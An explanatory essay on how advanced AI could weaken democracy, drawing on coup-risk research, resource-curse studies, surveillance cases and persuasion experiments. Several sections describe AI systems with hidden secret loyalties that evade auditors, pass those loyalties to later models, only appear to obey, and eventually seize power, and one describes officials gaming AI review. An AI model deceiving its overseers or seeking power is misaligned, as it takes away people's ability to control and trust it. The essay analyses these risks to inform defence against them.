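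David Hume thought that rulers had nothing to support them but opinion. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball quotes Hume and warns that this may stop being true once machines can do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants. Ball helped write Trump's AI plan and now works at OpenAI, though he was giving his own views.

### Three ways AI could weaken this check

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that depends on advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that such coups could happen even in established democracies. It considers AI far more capable than any available when it was written, able to surpass the best human experts at tasks such as political strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. The paper makes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. In the scenarios it treats as most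 plausible, the person involved starts with much more modest aims.

The simplest danger is that a leader replaces human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him, meaning that they reliably act for him and no one else. In one scenario, a country facing a hostile rival buys robots to replace some of its soldiers. Its president insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to give them orders. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the president, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

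Davidson and colleagues expect strong public pressure for government AI to follow the law, but they still worry, partly because leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems. A president who believes that civil servants are obstructing the programme he was elected on may see loyal AI as a victory for voters. It is also hard to specify what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when courts, legislators and the president disagree about what the law is. In a war or pandemic, a government may deploy AI quickly and with little scrutiny.

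A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The system would appear to work for the army or the civil service while advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are best placed to create such systems, though officials or foreign spies might also try. In early 2025 researchers could already train models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to detect.

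Secret loyalties would become more dangerous if AI did most AI research. Fewer people would be watching the work, and one generation of secretly loyal systems could build the same loyalty into the next. It is uncertain whether auditors could detect this, because their methods will also improve. They would struggle if they had weaker AI than the company or could not examine how it had trained its models. A head of government could have a company make its AI secretly loyal to him, but the AI running his ministries could also be secretly loyal to its supplier.

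The remaining danger is that a few people get exclusive access to very powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company could have computers capable of about 10^23 operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the number of human-level workers the company could run would be between

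10^23 / 10^17 = 1 million and 10^23 / 10^13 = 10 billion

The range is enormous, and nobody knows whether AI will match the brain's efficiency. But even at the lower figure, whoever controlled the company would have more expert staff than most governments. A president could gain control of this workforce by merging the leading companies into a national project and restricting access on security grounds, and might sincerely believe this was necessary.

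### From backsliding to an executive coup

Davidson separates military coups from executive coups, in which executive aggrandisement goes far enough to end the old legal order. Wiblin (2025) calls the AI-assisted version "autocratisation" in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, a summary of another interview. Military coups are very rare in established democracies. Executive coups are also rare there, but these countries have lately looked less secure against them.

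Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades and which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. The change was slow, and opponents had several chances to stop it. Military officers detained President Hugo Chávez for two days in April 2002 before others restored him. He lost a referendum on abolishing term limits in 2007, then won another in 2009. The opposition won control of the legislature in 2015, but a supreme court full of government allies blocked nearly everything it did. Chávez and his successor said they were protecting a popular revolution from plotters, and some officers had in fact plotted against Chávez in 2002.

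AI could help the leader while this kind of struggle is still going on. A government that wants to get around a check on its power needs people to find legal loopholes, predict how opponents will react and persuade the public. If only one side had superhuman AI, that side might win most of these contests without breaking a law. Davidson and colleagues list finding weaknesses in constitutional safeguards among the tasks such AI could do.

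Good enough AI could also free a leader from having to choose between competent officials and loyal ones. Purging the civil service usually removes competent people, and replacements who are both capable and loyal are scarce. That may be one reason why backsliding tends to damage a state's administrative capacity. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes another scenario, in which a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, giving priority to his directives and making only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest and the press objects, but the AI systems do the officials' work, and a court under pressure from the president allows the plan to continue. The same systems could then help the government watch its opponents, censor them and choose which of them to investigate.

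This scenario doesn't require a conspiracy at the start. The president might want only faster services and fewer obstructive officials, which are reasonable aims. He might think about staying in power illegally only years later, when he sees that nobody could stop him. Critics would have struggled to prove that the first step was dangerous.

After an executive coup, AI could make the new regime harder to remove. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually returned power to civilians, because so many parts of society were dissatisfied and the country needed their cooperation. A government that could automate their work might simply carry on. It could also replace the supporters who had helped it win power, and so reduce the risk of a coup from inside. (A state that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would have less reason to listen to them in general.)

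Death has always limited personal rule, but Davidson and colleagues suggest that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. This is the most speculative part of their argument. They accept that other countries might prevent indefinite rule if the regime controlled only one state, but a regime with a large enough lead in AI might dominate those countries too.

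### The arithmetic of refusal

An illustration with invented numbers shows why the number of helpers matters. Suppose a plan needs N people, and each has an independent chance p of refusing and exposing it. The plan goes undisturbed with probability

(1 − p)^N

If p is 5% and the plan needs 100 people, the probability that it goes undisturbed is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. If it needs only 10, the probability is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. AI that did the work of the other 90 would therefore make the plan about 100 times as likely to go undisturbed, even though the remaining 10 people are no more loyal than before.

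Ten people would probably be more loyal than 100, though, because a leader can choose them more carefully. If each of the 10 had only a 1% chance of refusing, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them refused.

The formula assumes that people decide independently, which they rarely do. Suppose there is an even chance that the leader is popular, in which case each of the 100 people has a 1% chance of refusing, and an even chance that he is unpopular, in which case each has a 9% chance. The average is still 5%. But the plan now goes undisturbed with probability

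0.5 × 0.99^100 + 0.5 × 0.91^100 ≈ 0.18

That is 30 times the original figure of 0.006. A large group of people offers less protection than it seems to when its members share the same news, superiors and opinion of the leader.

Soldiers' beliefs about one another can also help the resisters. On AXRP, Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. A coup can therefore succeed even if most of the army dislikes it, as long as each soldier believes the others have accepted it. By the same logic, one general who publicly refuses can make refusal seem safer to everyone else.

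Copies of a single AI model, with the same training and similar instructions, will mostly make the same choice, so a thousand copies provide roughly one chance of refusal. If the model has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing the plan, there is a 95% chance that the whole AI workforce goes along, however large it is. If the plan also needs 10 people who each have an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that neither the AI nor any of the people refuses is 0.95 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 57%.

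If the model refuses an illegal order, the leader loses the entire AI workforce at once. But a leader who controls the system can test it privately beforehand and have it retrained if it refuses, whereas sounding out 100 officers about such an order would probably expose it.

Refusing also helps much less if the AI does nothing else. Davidson thinks a coup might succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the coup's leader and the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. Developers might well choose inaction as the safe default, since few people want armed robots to decide which side is right.

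### Rules that a later government can learn

These scenarios mostly need AI that doesn't exist yet. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), Andrew Peterson of the University of Poitiers describes a problem that could arise with more ordinary systems, and that even a well-meaning government could create. AI models give uncertain answers, but government decisions have to follow rules and survive legal challenge, so a government that uses AI to make decisions needs fixed criteria for approving them and records that an auditor can check. The criteria and records help to catch anyone who breaks the rules, but a later government can also study them to learn what will pass.

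Peterson imagines a leader who wants to turn a regulator against his opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, he would have to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively and give consistent reasons, and any of them might leak. If AI reviews the cases, loyal officials can revise a decision until it passes the AI's review. Each decision looks proper, because the abuse is in the choice of targets and how officials use the grey areas of the law.

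The boundary between decisions that pass review and decisions that raise an alarm is what Peterson calls the "alignment surface". Despite the name, it has nothing to do with whether an AI system has safe goals. His model has three stages:

1. Legislators and earlier governments set the safeguards, r. These limit how many versions of a decision officials can try, separate the people who review decisions from those who carry them out, and provide quick ways to reverse abuses.
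2. Under pressure to save money and time, a government decides how widely to use AI, x, and how far to standardise its approval rules, s. Peterson calls s "codification". A large x requires a large s, because human reviewers can't examine every doubtful case.
3. A new government inherits the system. With probability δ its leader is an autocrat who wants to use it to escape democratic limits.

An autocrat can succeed in two ways. He can break the rules openly, which works with probability F₀, and codification makes this harder because it leaves clearer evidence. Or he can abuse power in ways that pass review. The chance that at least one of the two works is

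F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + η × x × s

Here μ measures how exposed the system is to abuse that passes review. Part of this exposure, μ₀, would exist without AI. The rest grows with both the scale of AI use and the degree of codification, because the autocrat gets more opportunities to attempt such abuse and can reuse what he learns. Better safeguards reduce μ₀ and η.

Peterson gives no real-world values, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that AI use is extensive (η × x = 0.8 and μ₀ = 0) and that codification reduces the success of open abuse quickly at first, then more slowly.

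| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Half (s = 0.5) | 12.5% | 33% | 41% |
| Full (s = 1) | 0% | 55% | 55% |

Some codification makes the country safer, but full codification makes it less safe than having none. The results also depend heavily on how widely the government uses AI. If it used AI a quarter as widely, the figures in the last column would be 50%, 21% and 18%.

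In general, a little more codification raises the risk when

(1 − F₀) × η × x > the rate at which codification is still reducing F₀

The risk rises when codification increases hidden abuse by more than it reduces open abuse. This is most likely when a government already uses AI widely and keeps good records, because there is little open abuse left to prevent.

The result depends heavily on Peterson's assumptions that stable rules are easier to exploit and that the benefits of codification diminish. Both are plausible, but more precise rules can also shrink the grey areas that an autocrat needs. Peterson acknowledges that if these areas shrink fast enough, the problem could disappear. Bureaucrats exploited written rules long before AI. AI may matter mainly because it applies such rules to many more decisions and removes the officials who would have objected.

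The model may be too optimistic in another respect, because it treats each weak point as independent. Agencies often share software and training data, so a trick that works in one might work in others. The damage could also last, because a democratic government that later won power would probably remove only part of the system. Rebuilding it would be expensive, and public services would depend on it.

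Peterson predicts that, after a change of government, agencies that rely heavily on standardised AI review should have more disputed decisions that still pass. This prediction seems to be untested so far, so the model is best read as a warning about how to design such systems. It gives no reason to abandon audit records. In Peterson's extended version, these are purely helpful when agencies can keep them without making the approval rules easier to exploit.

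### How likely is it?

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The essay appeared in November in the newsletter of Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, so it is not an independent check on his argument.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who gave a 50% chance to both happening would get an overall figure of about 11.5%, before adding any risk from futures in which alignment fails. The figures have wide ranges and combine the author's gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Another well-informed person could reach 3% or 50% without making any obvious mistake.

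Heads of government play a part in more than half of this risk. The two largest contributors are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes involving company leaders come to about 8%. The source's wording is ambiguous, but this figure probably refers to company leaders acting without a head of government, since the main reason given for it is that a company would have to get past its own government.

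That reason is fairly persuasive. The American government could regulate a dangerous company, seize its computers or arrest its managers. The dispute with Anthropic showed how quickly it can act, even against a company that has only refused a contract term. But officials must first notice that a company is becoming too powerful, and they are less likely to notice if the government's own AI testing teams have lost staff, as the Commerce Department's centre has.

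If democracies race to stop an autocracy overtaking them, their governments will probably work more closely with the leading companies, perhaps in a single secret project. That would reduce the risk from the first of the two largest routes but could increase the risk from the second. The numbers are too uncertain to show which effect is larger. They also don't measure the chance that backsliding in the United States becomes permanent, because they cover the whole world and many routes unrelated to American politics.

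### What might prevent it

AI systems might refuse to help. Companies already train models to reject some requests, and a model that consistently rejected illegal orders could be a better check than human officials, since nobody can bribe it or threaten its family. But a government can often choose a supplier whose models refuse less. The D.C. Circuit treated the possibility that Claude might refuse a lawful order as a legitimate reason for the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic.

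Even a model that always obeyed the law would not stop a backsliding leader who acted lawfully. It would help the leader draft bills and fill vacancies, and once the leader's allies controlled the highest court, it might accept that court's view of what was legal. It might also lack the information to recognise an abuse. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to be easier to fool than people, because the systems usually know less about the situation and their operators can give them false information.

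AI capabilities might also spread too widely for any leader to monopolise them. Several companies now compete at the frontier, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that economic power is still dispersed, with no company earning even 1% of the world's income. Davidson and colleagues agree that coups would be much more likely if one AI project were far ahead. But competition mainly prevents exclusive access, which a president whose soldiers and clerks are loyal AI systems doesn't need. Even if his opponents have AI as good as his, they have no army or ministries to run with it.

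Courts, legislatures, journalists and voters could also use AI to defend themselves. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) imagines citizens using it to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, supports giving several branches of government access to the best systems. A congressional committee could then examine every contract and executive order, which its staff could never do by hand.

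AI would help overseers most where they lack time or expertise. It would do little for a legislature whose majority doesn't want to investigate its own leader, as often happens during backsliding. Peterson's argument also suggests that insiders would keep an advantage, because they can see which decisions pass review while outsiders have to guess. Even if AI helps a judge identify an illegal order more quickly, someone still has to enforce the ruling.

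Finally, a leader who used AI to take power might not be able to control the AI. If the systems were obviously misaligned, he would have good reason not to use them. But they might only appear to obey him. Davidson and colleagues think that a coup with such systems could succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself. The public would have lost control either way. The risk of losing power to the AI gives a careful leader a selfish reason to hold back, but a leader who feared that a rival was about to act first might go ahead anyway.

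## Would democracy last if states no longer needed their citizens' labour?

Every government depends on people who pay taxes, do skilled work and fight its wars, and this gives citizens some power beyond their votes. If AI did most of that work, citizens could lose this power gradually, even if no leader attempted a coup. Some researchers doubt that democracy would survive the loss.

### Taxpayers, workers and soldiers

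*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on how democracies arose and argues that many rulers shared power because they needed something from their citizens. Wars required large armies and high taxes, and leaders found both easier to raise when they offered political rights. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. Industrial economies later needed educated workers, which gave elites a reason to pay for schools and gave workers more bargaining power. Sharing power also seems to have made countries richer. In one estimate the paper cites, income per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic.

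Automation could weaken all of these reasons. Drones would replace many soldiers, AI would do skilled work, and governments would tax AI companies instead of wages. Autocracies might also get better at planning their economies, since AI could process more information than Soviet planners could handle. An elite that needed nobody else might come to see elections only as a threat, especially if rising inequality meant that voters could take more from it.

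The American government still needs its taxpayers, because individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue. But the richest 1% pay about 40% of the income tax, and everyone else has the vote too, so political power doesn't depend only on how much tax people pay.

### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without anyone intending it. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also just by being needed. Companies have to pay workers, who then spend their wages on what they want, and a government that recruits its police from the public can't treat that public too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it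 because no society has ever lacked it.

Competition could remove democratic control one step at a time. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose customers to one that didn't, and a government that kept human administrators would fall behind its rivals. AI companies would spend some of their growing profits on lobbying for more automation. Citizens might still vote and enjoy better public services, while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones. In a worse version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving many people unable to afford necessities.

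People could earn more even as they lose influence. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that, in a competitive economy, wages can rise while labour's share of national income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60% of it, roughly the American share over the past century. AI then raises output to 400, but the workers' share falls to 20%, so their wages rise from 60 to 80. If the government taxes wages and profits alike at 30%, workers pay 24 instead of 18, but their share of tax revenue falls from 60% to 20%. A general strike would then cost the government a much smaller share of its income.

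In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, and the expectation of advanced AI could itself provoke a social upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their economic power to influence both governments and public opinion. That explains why resistance might fail, but gives little reason to expect people to lose power without open resistance. American politics in 2026 supports Jedlička's claim that people organise, since candidates fought elections over AI and most voters in both parties wanted more regulation. But Congress has still passed almost no law on frontier AI, which supports Kulveit and colleagues.

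### How people won the vote

The labour argument assumes that citizens won the vote because they were useful to the state. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) instead argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the threat of revolution was the main reason Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer men the vote. Earl Grey told the British parliament in 1831 that his reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Britain's 1867 reform, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, came a year after riots in Hyde Park.

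An elite that fears revolution could give the poor money, but it may stop paying once the danger passes. Suppose redistribution is worth 10 a year to the poor, and a revolution would be worth 5 a year once the destruction it causes is subtracted. If the poor can threaten revolution in eight years out of ten, and the elite pays only in those years, its promise is worth about 8 a year. That is more than they would gain from revolution, so they accept it. If they can threaten revolution in only two years out of ten, the promise is worth about 2, and they will settle only for the vote, which lets them secure the full 10 every year.

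This reasoning could explain why Germany, which had Europe's strongest labour movement, got a welfare state before it got real democracy. It is also worrying for an age of AI. If surveillance and automated weapons made revolution hopeless, its value would fall to zero and the elite would have no need to offer either money or votes. (Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected one of their formal results, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) discusses, so the example illustrates only the basic idea.)

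*Workers of the World, Unite!* tested the theory on European suffrage reforms between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat of revolution. It found strong support for the theory, some evidence that war also led to reform, and little support for the view that economic modernisation did. For example, the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. However, revolutions can spread ideas as well as fear to neighbouring countries, and this method can't easily separate the two effects.

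Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democratisation, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens aren't noticeably more democratic. But European revolutionaries depended less on privately owned guns than on crowds, strikes and soldiers who changed sides.

Ideas and organisation clearly mattered in some cases. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing attitudes, more than any threat of revolution, won British women the vote. India adopted universal suffrage in 1950, when about four in five of its people couldn't read and very few paid income tax. Its leaders had promised everyone the vote during a long mass campaign for independence.

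Rights can also outlast the need that produced them. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, largely because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. The draft ended two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Pensioners no longer work, but they vote in large numbers, so politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. These examples suggest that democracy could survive a good deal of automation, but they don't show that it would survive full automation, because in each case the state still needed most of its other citizens.

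### What oil-rich states show

Oil states offer the closest real comparison, since a government funded by oil needs fewer taxpayers. In *The intelligence curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI would give governments and companies similar reasons to stop investing in people. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, which eventually runs out and still takes some workers to produce.

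Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, studied what happened when the world price of a country's main export rose. Most countries produce too little to affect the world price, so their politics are unlikely to have caused the rise. Caselli and Tesei measured political change on a scale from −10 (extreme autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). These windfalls had no effect on democracies and almost none on deeply entrenched autocracies, but they made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic. For instance, the price of oil, Kazakhstan's main export, doubled in the three years before 2002. That year Kazakhstan's president introduced strict rules for political parties, the number of legal parties fell from 19 to 8, and the country's score dropped from −4 to −6.

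Caselli and Tesei argue this happens because more revenue makes power more valuable and also pays for the vote-buying or repression that keeps leaders in office. In 2011, however, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no evidence that oil windfalls lead to autocracy. Caselli and Tesei reply that Haber and Menaldo's measure partly reflected how much oil a country produced, which political change can affect.

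Citizens of an oil state may live well without any power. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, wrongly describes most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies, each earned about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in the Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to rulers' fear of revolt. If they are right, a ruler whom AI protected from revolt would have less reason to be generous.

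Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But The Intelligence Curse puts oil at only about 30% of Norwegian state revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway still needs its workers and taxpayers, so it shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, which is easier than staying democratic when the state no longer needs its citizens' labour.

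### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson describe freedom as a balance between the state and society. The state must be strong enough to enforce laws and provide services, and society must be organised enough to restrain it. They call a state that crushes society a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and one too weak to protect anyone an "absent Leviathan". The corridor between these two is narrow because the state and society each keep trying to gain power, and a country stays inside it only if both grow stronger together.

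Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply this to AI that matches or exceeds people at every decision-making task. They think it could push countries out of the corridor on either side. A government can control only what it can measure, and such AI could let it monitor almost everything its citizens do, which leads towards despotism. But if such AI spreads widely, companies and private groups might organise people and AI agents better than the state does. Wealthy residents might, for example, buy AI-run security and arbitration, then object to paying for public police and courts. The state could lose revenue and respect until it could no longer govern.

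Automation might also directly weaken society relative to the state. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that employment in manufacturing makes mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. People who no longer work together would have to organise in some other way, though the internet has already made that easier.

Bullock and colleagues don't say whether despotism or a weak state is more likely, and a theory that predicts opposite failures is hard to prove wrong. Much depends on who controls the best AI. Despotism would be more likely if a few companies controlled it and worked closely with a government, whereas models that anyone can copy would make a weak state more likely. A country could also have both problems at once, with efficient surveillance and poor public services.

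Despotism might not be stable either. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Many of these states justify their rule by economic growth, which will persuade few people who have lost their jobs. Governments also can't motivate AI systems through loyalty or fear of punishment. But angry citizens endanger a ruler only if they can still disrupt something he needs. He might also buy them off, as the Gulf monarchies do, and von Knebel thinks that autocracies of this kind could be the most stable.

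### Could voters secure a share first?

Voters could use their current power to claim part of the wealth automation creates. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that taxes on AI have moved from theory to concrete proposals within a few years. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has suggested an "AI Horizon Fund", paid for by technology companies, to support workers and infrastructure. The paper adds that such taxes could also pay for AI regulators, who struggle to compete with companies for staff. *Position* argues that governments must pass these taxes before they lose their reasons to care about citizens.

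Acting early solves only part of the problem, because a later government can repeal a tax or keep the money. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 its governor, Bill Walker, facing a large budget deficit, cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Walker became unpopular and abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018. Voters could punish him for the cut, but if elections had stopped mattering, little would have deterred him from cutting the rest.

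Giving citizens shares in AI companies might protect them better than a yearly payment, because taking someone's property is usually harder than reducing a benefit. But owners need courts that will enforce their rights against the government. Another difficulty, which Drago and Laine warn about, is that a country that taxes AI heavily to support its people could fall behind countries that don't.

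### What backsliding adds

When Norway found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. A study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, cited in The Intelligence Curse, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already highly democratic did not. Botswana's history suggests that a country needn't be rich to stay democratic after such a discovery. It found diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and has held competitive elections ever since.

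Automation may therefore do less harm to a country with strong institutions than to one where they have already weakened. None of these studies covers a rich democracy that is already backsliding when a windfall arrives, and such a country might resemble Norway more than Kazakhstan. But faster growth might not stop the backsliding. Von Knebel cites evidence that economic development makes democratic decline less likely to begin but offers no protection once it has begun.

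In the United States, the most relevant weakness may be Congress's loss of control over spending. If presidents can withhold approved money, as the administration did in 2025, they could also withhold an AI dividend that Congress had to fund each year. A permanent entitlement like Social Security, which needs no yearly vote, would be harder to withhold.

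## Has AI so far strengthened governments or divided voters?

Governments have used AI to watch people for more than a decade, though robot armies and economies without workers are still predictions. Voters already discuss politics with chatbots and read posts that algorithms choose for them. The best evidence that AI has strengthened a government comes from China. There is less evidence that AI has divided voters, and in some experiments it brought them closer together.

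### Facial recognition and protest in China

Chinese police buy facial recognition through public contracts, so researchers can see when and where they buy it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition firms with 9,267 protests, demands and threats recorded in news reports between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of normal variation), the agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

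Unrest and purchases might rise together for another reason, such as fast economic growth. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious link to police orders. They isolated the unrest that local weather helped cause on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Purchases rose after this unrest too, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

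It is harder to show that the technology works. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. The researchers instead asked whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest in places that already had more facial recognition. In their basic estimate,

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

A is the amount of facial recognition that local security agencies had already bought, in standard deviations above the average. The effect is 0.92 when A is 0, the average, and 0.69 when A is 1, a quarter less. A similar increase in combined purchases of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference, which is evidence against the idea that well-run local governments simply have both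 more technology and less unrest.

The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is stronger than the evidence that purchases reduce unrest. The estimate in the formula falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, though it meets it once the researchers adjust for income, population and government revenue. Nobody assigned the technology at random, and news reports miss some protests. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

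They did find signs that repression and innovation reinforce each other. Firms that won a security contract after unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the recruits worked at desks. This is a small, real example of a government needing fewer people to keep control, which worries researchers who study AI-enabled coups.

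These data end before ChatGPT existed. In November 2022 crowds protested against Covid lockdowns in several Chinese cities full of cameras, so surveillance doesn't prevent all unrest, though police reportedly used phone and camera records to trace some protesters afterwards. The same four researchers also studied other countries in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and their institutions tended to deteriorate at around the same time. The technology may have contributed, but a government already planning a crackdown also has good reason to buy it.

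### Surveillance under different governments

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in China, Russia, Israel, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. It finds similar weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, including police access to data collected for other purposes, gaps in the law, and safeguards that users could ignore.

Moscow's metro introduced facial recognition as a convenient way to pay. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. They also arrested some former protesters shortly before public holidays, when no new protest had begun. A Russian law passed that year limits companies' use of biometric data but exempts the security services.

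Repression doesn't always need sophisticated AI. In Xinjiang, where the Chinese government says it is preventing terrorism, advanced cameras supplied data to the police database, but simple fixed rules then determined whom to detain.

Israel is a democracy by the indices that Sania and colleagues use. Its army used a system called Lavender to recommend people in Gaza as military targets, with a reported error rate of 10%. The army said analysts checked each target against international law. Investigative reporters found some analysts spent about 20 seconds on the check, mainly to confirm that the target was male. People in Gaza can't vote in Israeli elections, so they can't use them to object.

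In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition to look for suspects, although no specific law governs the technology. Auditors from the University of Essex found that operators had wide discretion to decide when using it was proportionate. Amsterdam tested a system to detect welfare fraud and found that it wrongly flagged more applications from people without Dutch citizenship. The system also performed worse than the existing method, and the city abandoned the system.

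Sania and colleagues conclude that a country's type of government doesn't fully explain which of these weaknesses appear. Their evidence supports that, but they looked for features that help authoritarian control and left for later research the features that restrain it. The only system they could confirm had been dismantled was Amsterdam's, where officials had published test results that critics could use. This is only one case, but it fits the argument that democracies correct mistakes more easily.

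### Licence plates and immigration in the United States

The American system in the comparison belongs to a private company, Flock Safety. Its cameras read car number plates in more than 6,000 cities, and its customers include police forces, shops and homeowners' associations. Police can search one another's records across the country, which helps them find stolen cars and missing children and also lets them trace where a car has been without asking a judge.

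In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had run more than 4,000 searches of Flock's licence-plate camera data for federal agencies or with an immigration purpose. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock at the time, but its officers could ask local police for help. The Trump administration says it is enforcing laws passed by Congress, as the president promised voters in 2024, and that criminals are its priority. ICE says it uses such technology to investigate crime while respecting privacy.

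Legal limits vary by state. Illinois forbids police to share plate data for immigration enforcement, and California forbids them to share it with federal or out-of-state agencies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain extended records of a phone's location, but it has long held that people have little privacy on public roads. It has not decided which principle applies to a national network of plate readers. Users must give a reason for each search, but Sania and colleagues note that many of the reasons are too vague for an auditor to judge.

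State officials have enforced some of these limits. In August 2025 an audit by Illinois's secretary of state found that federal border officers had access to the state's data, and Flock paused its federal pilot programmes. Broader control is difficult because thousands of police forces and private customers each decide what to share.

A plate search isn't in itself political repression, and nobody has shown that these searches helped the president's party win votes or silence opponents. The administration's treatment of foreign students comes closer to repression. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to search their social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that a visa was a privilege the government could withdraw from people who backed terrorists. That September a federal judge ruled that the administration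 had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech. Testimony at the trial described government analysts preparing reports on protesters, many of whose names came from a private website. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about the effects of AI, since people working from a list of names could do much of the same work without it.

### How persuasive is AI?

AI can also influence people by persuading them, without watching or threatening them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model tried to persuade the participant on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes. On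 average, the models moved participants' ratings 9.4 points further towards the position they argued for than the ratings of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

AI moved opinions only about 0.4 points more when it tailored its arguments to people's personal data, a tactic many fear will sway voters. Supplying more facts worked better. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. But the extra facts were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

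Persuasive AI may not stay limited to governments and large companies. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model and added a second system that chose the most persuasive of several replies. The small model then matched or beat a much larger frontier model from 2024 in persuasiveness.

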